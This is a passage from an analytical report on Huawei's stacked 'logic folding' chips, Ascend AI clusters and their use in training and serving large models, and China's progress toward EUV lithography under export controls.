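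Switching energy depends on capacitance and the square of the voltage, so Huawei's figures can be used to separate the energy saved by lower voltage from the effect of everything else, including shorter wires. The processor core voltages come from Epoch AI, and the NPU voltages come from Global Times' *Huawei paper reveals denser Kirin 2026 chip consumes less energy*. Huawei calls the 9050 Pro "Kirin 2026" in its papers.

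| At equal performance | Fast processor core | NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 1.1 V to 0.9 V | 0.85 V to 0.55 V |
| Saving from lower voltage alone | 33% | 58% |
| Total saving reported | 41% | 66% |
| Further saving from all other changes | 12% | 19% |

The NPU can use such a low voltage because its clock runs 63% slower. To do the same work at that speed, it needs many more units working in parallel. Tom's Hardware reports that the NPU's area grew by 150% across the two dies. Geekerwan measured a peak of 68 trillion operations a second, 2.3 times the 29 trillion in Huawei's comparison, from 2.5 times as much silicon. Peak performance per square millimetre therefore did not improve. Folding let Huawei fit a larger NPU into a phone chip, but the larger NPU uses more silicon, which is a problem for a company short of wafers.

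The processor core is a better test of folding, because its work is harder to divide among parallel units. Huawei reports a 13% higher clock speed or a 41% cut in power. Epoch AI points out that the core doesn't achieve both at once, since it reaches the higher speed at 1.1 V and saves the power at 0.9 V and 2.5 GHz. Part of either gain may come from changes to the core's design.

### Density gains of 28% and 55%

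Huawei's papers give a density of 155 MTr/mm² for the Kirin 9030 Pro and 238 MTr/mm² for the folded chip, an increase of 53.5%. Huawei sometimes rounds this up to 55%, but ITHome reports that a Huawei statement in November used 53.5%.

A different named predecessor doesn't explain the 28% figure. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) cites China News Service for a 28% increase to the same 238 MTr/mm², also compared with the Kirin 9030 Pro. That would require a starting density of about 186 MTr/mm², above the 155 that Huawei gives. *Первый чип Huawei с технологией LogicFolding* (2026) repeats the 28% but describes the baseline only as the previous generation.

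The 28% may refer to the number of transistors on the whole chip. Each die in the 9050 Pro measures about 121 mm², while the single die in the 9030 Pro measured a little over 140 mm². Multiplying density by footprint gives an increase of 32% if the old die was 140 mm², and 28% if it was 145 mm². No source confirms this, and the 28% may be a mistake. The 53.5% is better supported, because it follows from the densities Huawei published and the starting density agrees with the SemiAnalysis teardown.

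### Density per footprint

Huawei calculates density as

2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

The 2 in the formula is the number of transistors, one n-type and one p-type, in a strip of a cell one gate pitch wide. With the dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner measured for N+3, the formula gives 2 / (57 nm × 228 nm), or 154 MTr/mm². Their figure is lower, at 113.4 MTr/mm², because they use the Bohr measure, which is based on the size of two real circuits.

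Huawei calculates the density of a stack by adding the transistors in both layers but counting the footprint only once. This measures how much circuitry fits above a given area of the package, not how finely SMIC can print. The 9050 Pro has 238 million transistors per mm² of footprint, but they are spread over two layers, so the average is 119 million per mm² of silicon, less than the unfolded chip's 155 million. Its two dies use about 70% more silicon in total than the unfolded chip to hold roughly 30% more transistors.

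The choice of measure also explains most of the disagreement about Huawei's target for 2031. Epoch AI gives 400 MTr/mm², using Huawei's formula, while Ahmad and Wagner give 295 after converting the roadmap to the Bohr measure. Multiplying Huawei's figures by 113.4/155 gives almost the same values as theirs. The Bohr figure for 2026 below comes from that conversion.

| Huawei's roadmap (MTr/mm² of footprint) | Huawei's formula | Bohr measure |
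|---|---|---|
| 2025, one layer | 155 | 113 |
| 2026, first folded chip | 238 | about 174 |
| 2030 | 292 | 215 |
| 2031 | 400 | 295 |

The date is less firm than the table suggests. He Tingbo's paper projects more than 400 by 2031 in one place, and a rise toward 400 and beyond between 2026 and 2035 in another. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports the longer period.

Counting by footprint makes other companies' stacks look much denser too. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that AMD's MI450X, an AI chip with an N2 die on top of an N3P die, has a theoretical density of 460 MTr/mm² in 2026. This should be compared with 295 for Huawei's stack, not 400, so AMD's would be more than 50% denser, five years earlier. The 460 is an upper limit because it assumes that both dies are full of dense logic.

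Two full layers of N+3 can't exceed about 310 MTr/mm² by Huawei's formula, so Huawei needs something more to reach its target of 400. Ahmad and Wagner suggest a third layer, some use of EUV or further shrinking with DUV. By their projected dimensions, two layers of N+4 would give 374 and two layers of N+5 would give 444. Huawei could therefore reach the target with two layers, but only if SMIC improved its process to N+5.

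### Yields multiply when the dies are untested

If a factory bonds two dies without knowing whether they work, the stack works only when both do:

stack yield = yield of die 1 × yield of die 2 × bonding yield

He Tingbo's paper describes bonding whole wafers, and its July version lists "wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding" among the keywords. The factory can test the dies before bonding but can't choose which ones to pair, because each die's position on one wafer determines which die it is bonded to on the other. Alternatively, the factory can cut up one wafer and bond only its working dies to working dies on the other.

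The table uses the 0.26 defects per cm² that follow from Epoch AI's assumed 70% yield for a phone die. It assumes that both wafers have that defect density and that bonding never fails.

| Size of each die | Yield of one die | Yield of an untested pair | Good stacks from two wafers, untested | Good stacks from two wafers, tested first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone) | 70% | 49% | about 225 | about 320 |
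| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 12% | about 18 | about 50 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | under 2% | about 1 | about 8 |

Folding a design onto two stacked dies reduces yield only when it adds silicon or when the bonding fails. Two 200 mm² dies yield 59% each, so a pair stacked without testing yields 35%, the same as a single 400 mm² die. But Huawei wants to fold its AI chips mainly to add silicon, because it needs far more transistors in each package.

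Testing the dies before bonding them avoids most of the loss, but makes bonding slower and more difficult because the machine has to align every die separately. The alignment error must be below 0.5 µm, according to He Tingbo's paper. Spare computing units would also reduce the loss, as they do on single dies.

Huawei's paper gives a yield of nearly 100% "with smart redundancy", but this appears to describe the vertical connections (TSVs) and not the finished chip. It reports that fewer than 100 TSVs in a million fail and that spares fix 99.9% of failures. A chip with 80,000 TSVs would have up to eight failures, and fewer than one chip in 100 would have any left after repair. The dies themselves can still have defects. ITHome notes that Huawei uses the 9050 Pro only in its most expensive Mate 90 models, which may mean that the yield of finished packages is low or that Huawei is reserving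 its best chip for the phones that earn the most.

### Heat, power and memory

A phone chip draws perhaps 10 W, while an Ascend draws hundreds. In a stack, heat from the die farther from the cooler has to pass through the other die, and two dies running at full power produce twice as much heat as one over the same footprint.

He Tingbo answered the concern about heat in September with a paper titled *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* According to 李佳's *华为何庭波更新韬定律论文* (2026), the NPU's power density fell by 73%, and the designers staggered the hottest blocks so that they did not overlap. But in an earlier folded signal processor, power fell by 25% while the footprint shrank by 40%, which raised the power density by 24%. Huawei's redesign for 2027 brings the power density below that of the unfolded version. 财联社's *韬定律，细节再公开* (2026) adds that removing heat from the lower layer is still a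 problem.

Like the NPU, AI chips have many parallel units that can run slowly at low voltage, which helps. Suppose a designer stacks two identical layers and halves the power of each to keep the total heat unchanged. If voltage can fall in proportion to clock speed, power falls with the cube of the speed, so each layer runs at 79% of its original speed. The stack then does about 1.6 times as much work as one layer at full power, with twice the silicon. A chip that already runs near its minimum voltage would gain less.

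A stacked chip has to be supplied with power as well as cooled. At 0.8 V, a 10 W chip draws about 12 amperes and a 500 W chip about 625. Current for the upper die passes through TSVs in the lower one, so a folded Ascend may lose more than the 8% of area that the Kirin loses.

Folding logic also doesn't bring in more data. HBM connects along the edges of the logic die. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles its edge length, and a second layer of logic adds computing units without adding any edge. In the long term, Huawei plans to bond memory directly above or below the logic, so that connections can cover the whole surface. It also plans to deliver power through the back of the chip. Both changes would add to the difficulties of folding logic.

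Design software is another obstacle. Researchers at Peking University have built a tool for folded chips that cut wire length by 30% in their own tests. In October, Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone chips, still listed design tools and differences between wafers among the main challenges, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為首款邏輯折疊晶片量產 麒麟9050系列晶體管密度增53%*.

### Nvidia's stacks and Huawei's tools

Huawei plans to gain experience by stacking dies in three more generations of Kirin phone chips before it does the same with the Ascend 990 in about 2030. Phone chips suit this purpose because their dies are small and run cool, and Huawei sells enough phones to keep the bonding line busy.

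Nvidia will reportedly stack logic two years earlier, in Feynman. Epoch AI estimates that two layers of TSMC's A16 process would hold more than 500 million transistors per mm² of footprint, compared with 137 million for the single-layer Ascend 970 on N+4. If Huawei then stacked two layers of N+4, it would reach about 275 million. Nvidia's advantage would fall from nearly fourfold to just under twofold, about what it is in single-layer density today. Stacking can therefore offset the further advantage Nvidia would gain with Feynman, but it can't make up for Huawei's less dense process when both companies stack.

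China already has some experience of hybrid bonding. The memory maker YMTC uses it for flash memory, which runs cooler and tolerates defects better than logic. Epoch AI's list of tools shows few restrictions on the bonding itself:

| Step | Main suppliers | Export-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Bonding two whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding tested dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
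| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions |
| Etching holes for TSVs | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam only |
| Filling TSVs with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |

Epoch AI concludes that two-layer stacks are still possible under the controls, but that the controls make it harder to improve yields and add layers. But even the two-layer Kirin needs TSVs, so Huawei's partners must already have some way of making them. Besi made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025, and 45% in the last three months of that year. This is consistent with Chinese firms adding bonding capacity, though Besi's figures do not show who the buyers are or what they make. The Chinese equipment maker Naura also introduced a hybrid bonder in March 2026.

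### What a folded Ascend would have to show

A folded pair of dies has to outperform the same two dies placed side by side, which is how Huawei builds the Ascend 950 now. If logic wafers are scarce, the stack also has to make up for the stacks that fail. At 0.26 defects per cm², two wafers provide about 50 side-by-side pairs of 400 mm² dies but only 18 working stacks if Huawei bonds the dies without testing them first. Each stack would have to be about 2.8 times as fast as a side-by-side pair to produce the same total computing power. If Huawei tested the dies first and 90% of the bonds succeeded, a stack would need to be only 11% faster.

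The Kirin's 13% higher clock speed would just exceed the lower of these thresholds if Huawei could repeat it on a chip that draws hundreds of watts. Huawei has reported nothing close to 2.8 times for the same amount of silicon. A lower defect density would help, but even at 0.14 defects per cm², an untested stack would have to be about 1.75 times as fast.

If HBM is scarcer than wafers, the case for stacking is stronger for Huawei. It could discard bad stacks before attaching any memory, so failures would waste only logic dies. But the extra computing power would mainly speed up processing prompts rather than generating answers.

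The most useful evidence would be how many good Ascend-sized stacks each pair of wafers yields and what speed they can sustain with both layers fully active. Until Huawei makes such a chip, the 2027 Kirin offers a smaller test. If Huawei moved to a 1 µm pitch and also put folded chips in its cheaper phones, that would suggest the bonding yield was good enough for a larger die.

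## Whether large clusters of weaker chips can train and run leading models

Huawei does not plan to stack logic in its Ascend AI chips until 2030, so for now it makes up for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. This already works for running trained models. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, serves a large model to the public on Ascend 950s. Training is harder. Meituan, a food delivery company, has trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on about 50,000 Chinese accelerators, but the model trails the best American ones, and SMIC may not have made the chips.

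### How many chips share one model

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, work out how every parameter should change, and update the model. Developers can give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch, then average the groups' results at the end of the step. They can also put different layers on different chips, or split each layer among several chips, which then have to exchange data while computing it.

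DeepSeek's and Meituan's models are mixtures of experts. Many of their layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. Expert parallelism places the experts on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back.

This travel costs nothing if the chips have other work to do in the meantime. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's paper on its V4 models, describes a method in which one group of experts calculates while the network delivers data for the next group. The chips never have to wait for the network if

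computing speed / network bandwidth ≤ calculations per token / bytes moved per token

In V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, processing a token in one expert takes 6hd calculations and moves 3h bytes, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and d is the width of the expert's inner layer. The limit is therefore 2d, or 6,144 calculations per byte.

The Ascend 950DT runs at about 1 petaflop in FP8 and can send 1 terabyte a second, a ratio of 1,000 operations per byte. A Blackwell chip is about five times as fast but can send only 0.9 terabytes a second to the rest of its rack, so its ratio is about 5,600, just within the limit. Between racks, its bandwidth drops to 0.1 terabytes a second and the ratio rises to 50,000. A weaker chip needs less bandwidth, so Huawei can spread experts over more chips before communication slows them down. DeepSeek tested the method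 on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and reports a speedup of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary serving.

Time lost to failures is harder to avoid than time lost to communication. In most training runs, one broken chip or cable stops all the others, and the developer has to restart from the last saved copy of the model. Suppose that each chip, with its share of the cables and switches, fails once in five years. A cluster of 12,500 chips would then run for about three and a half hours between failures, and one of 50,000 for only 53 minutes. If each restart took 20 minutes, the smaller cluster would lose 9% of its time and the larger one 27%. A developer who replaced each strong chip with four weak ones of the same total speed would therefore get less output, even if communication caused no delay.

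### CloudMatrix 384 and NVL72

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, most of which contain dies made by TSMC. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. The table uses SemiAnalysis figures from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* and prices from ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
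|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Peak 16-bit performance (petaflops) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per teraflop | 1.87 W | 0.81 W | 2.3 |
| Approximate price | $8 million | $2.6 million | 3.1 |

Tan (2025), in *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*, gave the same performance and memory bandwidth figures on behalf of Huawei.

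As a single machine, the CloudMatrix is the more powerful of the two. Its lead is larger in memory than in arithmetic, so it compares best on work that depends on memory, such as generating text. It uses 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of arithmetic and 1.8 times as much for the same memory bandwidth. It also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, 18 for each chip, any of which can fail.

### What the extra electricity costs

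Matching the CloudMatrix's 300 petaflops would take 1.67 Nvidia racks, which draw 242 kW, so Huawei's system uses 317 kW more for the same peak output. ChinaTalk puts the average industrial price of electricity in China at about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running at full power all year, the difference costs

317 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.06 = about $167,000

That is 2% of the system's $8 million price. Without the adjustment for output, one CloudMatrix uses 414 kW more than one NVL72, which costs about $218,000 a year. Cooling would add about a tenth to either figure.

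The hardware adds much more to the cost than the electricity does. At ChinaTalk's prices, 1.67 Nvidia racks cost $4.3 million, and a CloudMatrix with the same peak output costs $3.7 million more, which equals the cost of the extra electricity over 22 years. The owner also has to build a larger data center to power and cool the machines. At ChinaTalk's figure of $6 million per megawatt for construction in China, the additional 317 kW adds about $1.9 million.

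Huang is therefore right that China can use more electricity to make up for weaker chips. Power use matters more at a site with a fixed supply. ChinaTalk calculates that a 400 MW data center could power 2,154 NVL72s but only 520 CloudMatrix systems, and that the NVL72s could do about 1.9 times as much training work after allowing for memory bandwidth. Filling the data center with CloudMatrix systems would take about 200,000 Ascend 910Cs, a third of all that Huawei had made by the end of 2025.

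Huawei's newer Ascend chips may have removed much of the energy penalty for serving models. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimates from a model of the hardware, not from measurements, that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300, and a third as much as a 910C.

### The 8,192-chip Atlas 950

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, connects up to 8,192 chips and was planned to ship in the last quarter of 2026. In an NVL72, all the chips can send data at full speed at once, whichever chips they are sending to. The CloudMatrix 384 can do this too, according to Epoch AI, but the Atlas 950 can't.

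If every chip in one half of an NVL72 sends data to a chip in the other half, 36 chips send 0.9 terabytes a second each, and the network has to carry 32 terabytes a second between the halves. In an Atlas 950, the 4,096 chips in one half would send 1 terabyte a second each, so the network would need 126 times the capacity of Nvidia's. Huawei would have to install enough switches, cables and optical modules to carry that traffic at every level of the network.

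It uses a hierarchy instead. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Neighboring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip crosses links that many other chips share. The advertised 1 terabyte a second is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

Huawei hasn't published how much data the links leaving a group can carry, so outsiders can't calculate how much a job would slow down when it spreads across the whole machine. If those links could carry 256 terabytes a second, for example, each of the group's 1,024 chips would get a quarter of its advertised bandwidth when all of them sent data out of the group at once.

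Expert parallelism should suffer least. By DeepSeek's rule, a 950DT needs only about 0.16 terabytes a second of bandwidth to stay busy on V4-Pro's expert layers, so it could tolerate the fourfold reduction in this example. Epoch AI adds that most messages between experts are tiny, and Huawei says 96% are two bytes long. That would make the number of messages a chip can handle more important than the bandwidth of its links, although the other 4% could still carry most of the data.

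Jobs in which chips exchange little data also run well, such as serving different users from separate copies of a model. The worst case is splitting a single layer among chips in different groups, because those chips must exchange large amounts of data over the slowest links many times per step. Good software can avoid this by keeping such exchanges within a rack.

### What outsiders can see at Horinger

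Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had computing power equal to 81,000 H100s in August 2026, with 170 MW of power for its computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. It puts the site at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI uses satellite images to identify the cooling equipment and estimate how much power each building can use. It then works out the computing power from company statements, which chips were available, and how efficient they are. To judge when a building started operating, it looks for finished construction, water vapor above the cooling towers, parked cars, and the colored blurs that spinning fans leave in the images.

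| Date | Change | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 running | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 running | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 running | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2 running | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 running | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Satellite images can't show which chips are inside, so the estimate depends on Epoch AI's view that they are Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. The power figures fit that view, since Horinger uses about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, close to the 1.9 kW of a CloudMatrix. NVL72 racks with the same peak performance would need about 65 MW.

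Building 6 is due to use Ascend 950s, and Epoch AI's projection works out to about 1.8 kW per chip, including its share of the servers and network. A 950 counts as half an H100, so this is about 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent, more than in the older buildings. Huawei gave the 950DT more memory bandwidth than the 910C but less arithmetic throughput, a trade-off that helps more with running models than with training them.

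### Huawei's software

Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a set of tools that runs best on Nvidia chips. On Huawei's Ascend chips, an adapter called torch_npu translates each PyTorch operation into one from CANN, the company's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA. CANN also includes a compiler and HCCL, the library that moves data between chips. If any of these parts lacks a feature or has a bug, a program that works on Nvidia chips can fail or run slowly on Ascend chips.

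Popular programs for serving models need adapting too. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, reports that the Ascend port of one such program, vLLM, replaces large parts of the original and matches only some of the features available on CUDA, depending on the version. Blablová and Rahman call the software for Chinese chips bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented.

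DeepSeek had trouble with this software in 2025, when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. A lack of computing power was probably not the cause, because a weak but reliable cluster would still have finished the run, but later.

DeepSeek now writes much of its low-level code in TileLang, a language that a chipmaker can support by adapting one compiler. DeepSeek's programs can then run on different chips with fewer changes.

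### Pre-training

Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, takes a great deal of computation and requires the whole cluster to work in sync for weeks. The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training is Meituan's LongCat-2.0. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) described it as the largest model of its kind.

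Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token, and more than 35 trillion tokens of training text. The whole run took place on "AI ASIC superpods" (clusters of specialized AI chips) and used millions of accelerator-days. Meituan reports that no training problem forced it to return to an earlier version of the model. In a separate statement, Meituan said it had used 50,000 domestic chips but did not name the chipmaker, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*.

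A common approximation gives the amount of computing:

6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = about 10²⁵ operations

Meituan also reported a steady speed of more than a trillion tokens a day (杨, 2026, *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*). At that rate, training on 35 trillion tokens takes at most 35 days, or about 1.75 million chip-days on 50,000 chips. Cunningham reached almost the same figure, 1.7 million, by assuming how efficiently the chips ran. The claim is therefore internally consistent, though Meituan supplied most of the numbers.

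Training may have used only 17% of the cluster's rated performance. Processing a trillion tokens a day takes about 67 teraflops per chip, and each chip would be rated at 390 teraflops if it was a single Ascend die with half the 910C's rating. The share would be higher if Meituan usually trained on fewer than 50,000 chips at a time. About 8,000 H100s could have matched the cluster's speed at 40% of their rated performance.

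Meituan has not said which chips it used, but 杨 reports that the company improved fault handling in HCCL, Huawei's library, so the chips were very probably Huawei Ascends. According to eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0*, Meituan wrote on its blog that each device had much less memory than the 80 GB of an Nvidia H800. Cunningham concludes that the chips were probably Ascend 910Bs, which have 64 GB, rather than 910Cs, which have 128 GB.

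XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports a different guess, that the devices were 910Cs. A 910C has two dies with 64 GB of memory each, so both guesses fit if Meituan counted each die as a device. In that case, 50,000 devices would be 25,000 chips, and TSMC would probably have made most of the dies.

LongCat-2.0 is a good model but not a leading one. In Meituan's comparison, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham reports that outside tests place it lower, around Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Meituan's AI team was founded only in 2023, so its gap with the leading models may be due to weaker data and methods rather than to its chips.

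### DeepSeek V4 and later training

After pre-training, developers adjust the model with examples and reinforcement learning, which together are called post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the work is generating answers, which separate copies of the model can do with little communication, so reinforcement learning suits Ascend chips better than pre-training does.

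DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. Huawei said its chips had been used in some of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, limits the claim to part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model. Cunningham points out that Huawei did not say which stage of training.

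The timing and number format both suggest it was a later one. DeepSeek trains in FP8, which the 910C doesn't support directly. The Ascend 950 does, but it entered mass production only in the first quarter of 2026, too late for most of the pre-training of a model that was released in April. DeepSeek's paper also describes checking its code against programs written for CUDA, which suggests Nvidia chips were still its standard. The South China Morning Post reported at the time that the most advanced Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

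Researchers have since shown that Ascends can post-train V4. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team from Huawei and several research institutes in Shenzhen adjusted every parameter of the V4 models on 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*. Pre-training is a much larger job, so this does not show that Ascends can do it too.

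DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cunningham thinks this four-to-one ratio is reasonable for running models. For training, Cunningham's model estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers eight to ten times the performance of Huawei's 910C or 950DT, because training depends more on arithmetic and the larger Huawei cluster loses more time to communication and failures.

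### Serving

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend chips were handling large-scale public traffic for V4.1 Flash, and it released the code, called DeepInfer. The model has 552 billion parameters, according to NDTV Profit's *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture*. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* gives results from live operation on the 950DT. With an average input of 98,000 tokens, half of users waited no more than 277 milliseconds for the first token, and each answer then arrived at 138 tokens a second.

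This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because real users send requests of varying lengths at irregular times. The released code leaves out parts of the service, such as load balancing, so other companies can't copy the whole service, but they can test its main components on their own Ascend chips.

TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* compares the chip with one Blackwell chip in a GB200:

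| | 950DT as a share of Blackwell |
|---|---|
| Peak FP8 performance | 17% |
| Memory bandwidth | 50% |
| Speed of reading prompts | 33% |
| Speed of generating text | about 30% |

The Ascend's memory bandwidth largely explains why it generates text faster than its arithmetic speed would lead one to expect. Software improvements, including spreading the experts over 64 chips instead of 32, also raised each chip's speed 2.75-fold, from 2,469 tokens a second to about 6,800. But 64 chips are less than 1% of an Atlas 950, so the result is weak evidence of how well the larger system works.

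These figures probably show the Ascend at its best. DeepSeek designed V4 partly for serving on Huawei's chips, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). A model designed only for Nvidia's chips would probably run less well on the Ascend.

The service also appears to be profitable. DeepSeek says each card earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. At the recent price of about 250,000 yuan, a 950DT would earn back its cost in about three months of continuous use, not counting the rest of the server, staff and other expenses. Electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about 11 cents an hour.

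### What would count as frontier training without EUV

The examples differ in who made the chips as well as in the kind of work.

| Work | Model | Chips | Maker of the logic dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, failed in 2025 | DeepSeek R2 | Ascends, model not given | Not disclosed |
| Pre-training | LongCat-2.0 | Probably 910B or 910C | Mostly TSMC if 910C, otherwise uncertain |
| Undisclosed part of training | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Ascends, model not given | Not disclosed |
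| Post-training | DeepSeek V4 models | 910C | Mostly TSMC |
| Serving | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 950DT | SMIC |

TSMC's original 7 nm process did not use EUV either, so a TSMC die was not necessarily made with EUV. If Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on dies from that process, the model is evidence that chips of this density can pre-train a large model, but not that SMIC can make enough working chips.

The Ascend 950 allows a cleaner test because SMIC makes its logic dies on N+3. A convincing result would be a model pre-trained from scratch on 950DTs, with a teardown confirming that the chips contain SMIC's dies and Chinese HBM made without EUV. The model would also need to rank with the best in independent tests or meet Epoch AI's definition of a frontier model, which is one of the ten trained with the most computing at the time of its release. Its developer would need to publish the number of chips,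 the length of the run and the time lost to failures.

Such a run looks possible in theory. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The estimate assumes 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice LongCat's total. The same number of GB300s would need about five days. At the 49-day run's pace, the Ascends would take about 200 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 American order required developers to report a training run. They would take more than five years to perform 10²⁷.

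The final training run may also be a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a new model, because developers first have to test designs and data on smaller models. Cunningham therefore estimates that a K3-scale program would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so one developer could need up to a third of them, while others want the same chips to run models for users.

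Horinger already has enough computing power for a larger run than LongCat's. If all its chips trained one model at 17% of their rated performance, they could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 85 days. But the site's older Ascends include 910Cs with TSMC dies, so a successful run there would not show whether SMIC's chips can do the same.

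## What could lift the limit: Chinese lithography machines and changes in export rules

SMIC relies on multi-patterning because it cannot buy EUV machines. That would change if China built its own or if governments relaxed their export rules. Chinese AI companies could also avoid the problem by buying or renting foreign chips. None of these looked likely to happen soon in early December 2026. China had an EUV prototype that had made no chips, and its first immersion DUV machines were just entering production. The US Congress was preparing to tighten the export rules, and the Chinese government was holding back most imports of the best Nvidia chip that US rules allowed.

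### What an EUV machine has to do

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. One pulse flattens the droplet, and a stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons and give off light at 13.5 nm. Tin debris settles on the mirror that collects the light, so the source must keep the mirror clean while it runs.

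Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including glass and air. The light therefore travels through a vacuum, and the stages that carry the wafer and the reticle have to move quickly and precisely inside it. Mirrors replace the lenses. Each has dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, a few nanometres thick, and reflects only about 70% of the light. The reticle is a mirror too, so in a machine with ten other mirrors, the share of light that reaches the wafer is at most

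0.7¹¹ = 2%

The mirrors have to be smooth almost to the width of an atom, because bumps scatter light and blur the pattern. The reticle has to be nearly perfect, because the machine would print any flaw on every die. The resist has to work with few photons, because each carries 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many.

A laboratory can produce EUV light and even print a pattern with it long before a factory can use an EUV machine for production. ASML delivered its first two demonstration machines to research centers in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin volume production with EUV until about 2019. ASML spent much of those 13 years making the light source brighter and more reliable.

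### China's EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters learned from people familiar with the project that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year (Jacobs, *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*). The sources said the prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The team had used parts from older ASML machines, and Huawei was coordinating the companies and institutes involved.

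The mirrors were a particular difficulty. Carl Zeiss, which supplies ASML, takes months to make and align a set. A research institute in Changchun had got EUV light into an optical system, but its mirrors were still less accurate and consistent than Zeiss's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the prototype had still produced no chips.

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024, is developing an EUV light source based on research at Tsinghua University. SMIC's investment arm is among its backers. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), which calls the company Landau Flint, gives an output of more than 15 W and more than 100 hours of continuous running. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts. An exposure that takes 10 seconds with a 250 W source would take almost three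 minutes with 15 W. The company also lists a more powerful source, but it has only passed a proof-of-principle demonstration.

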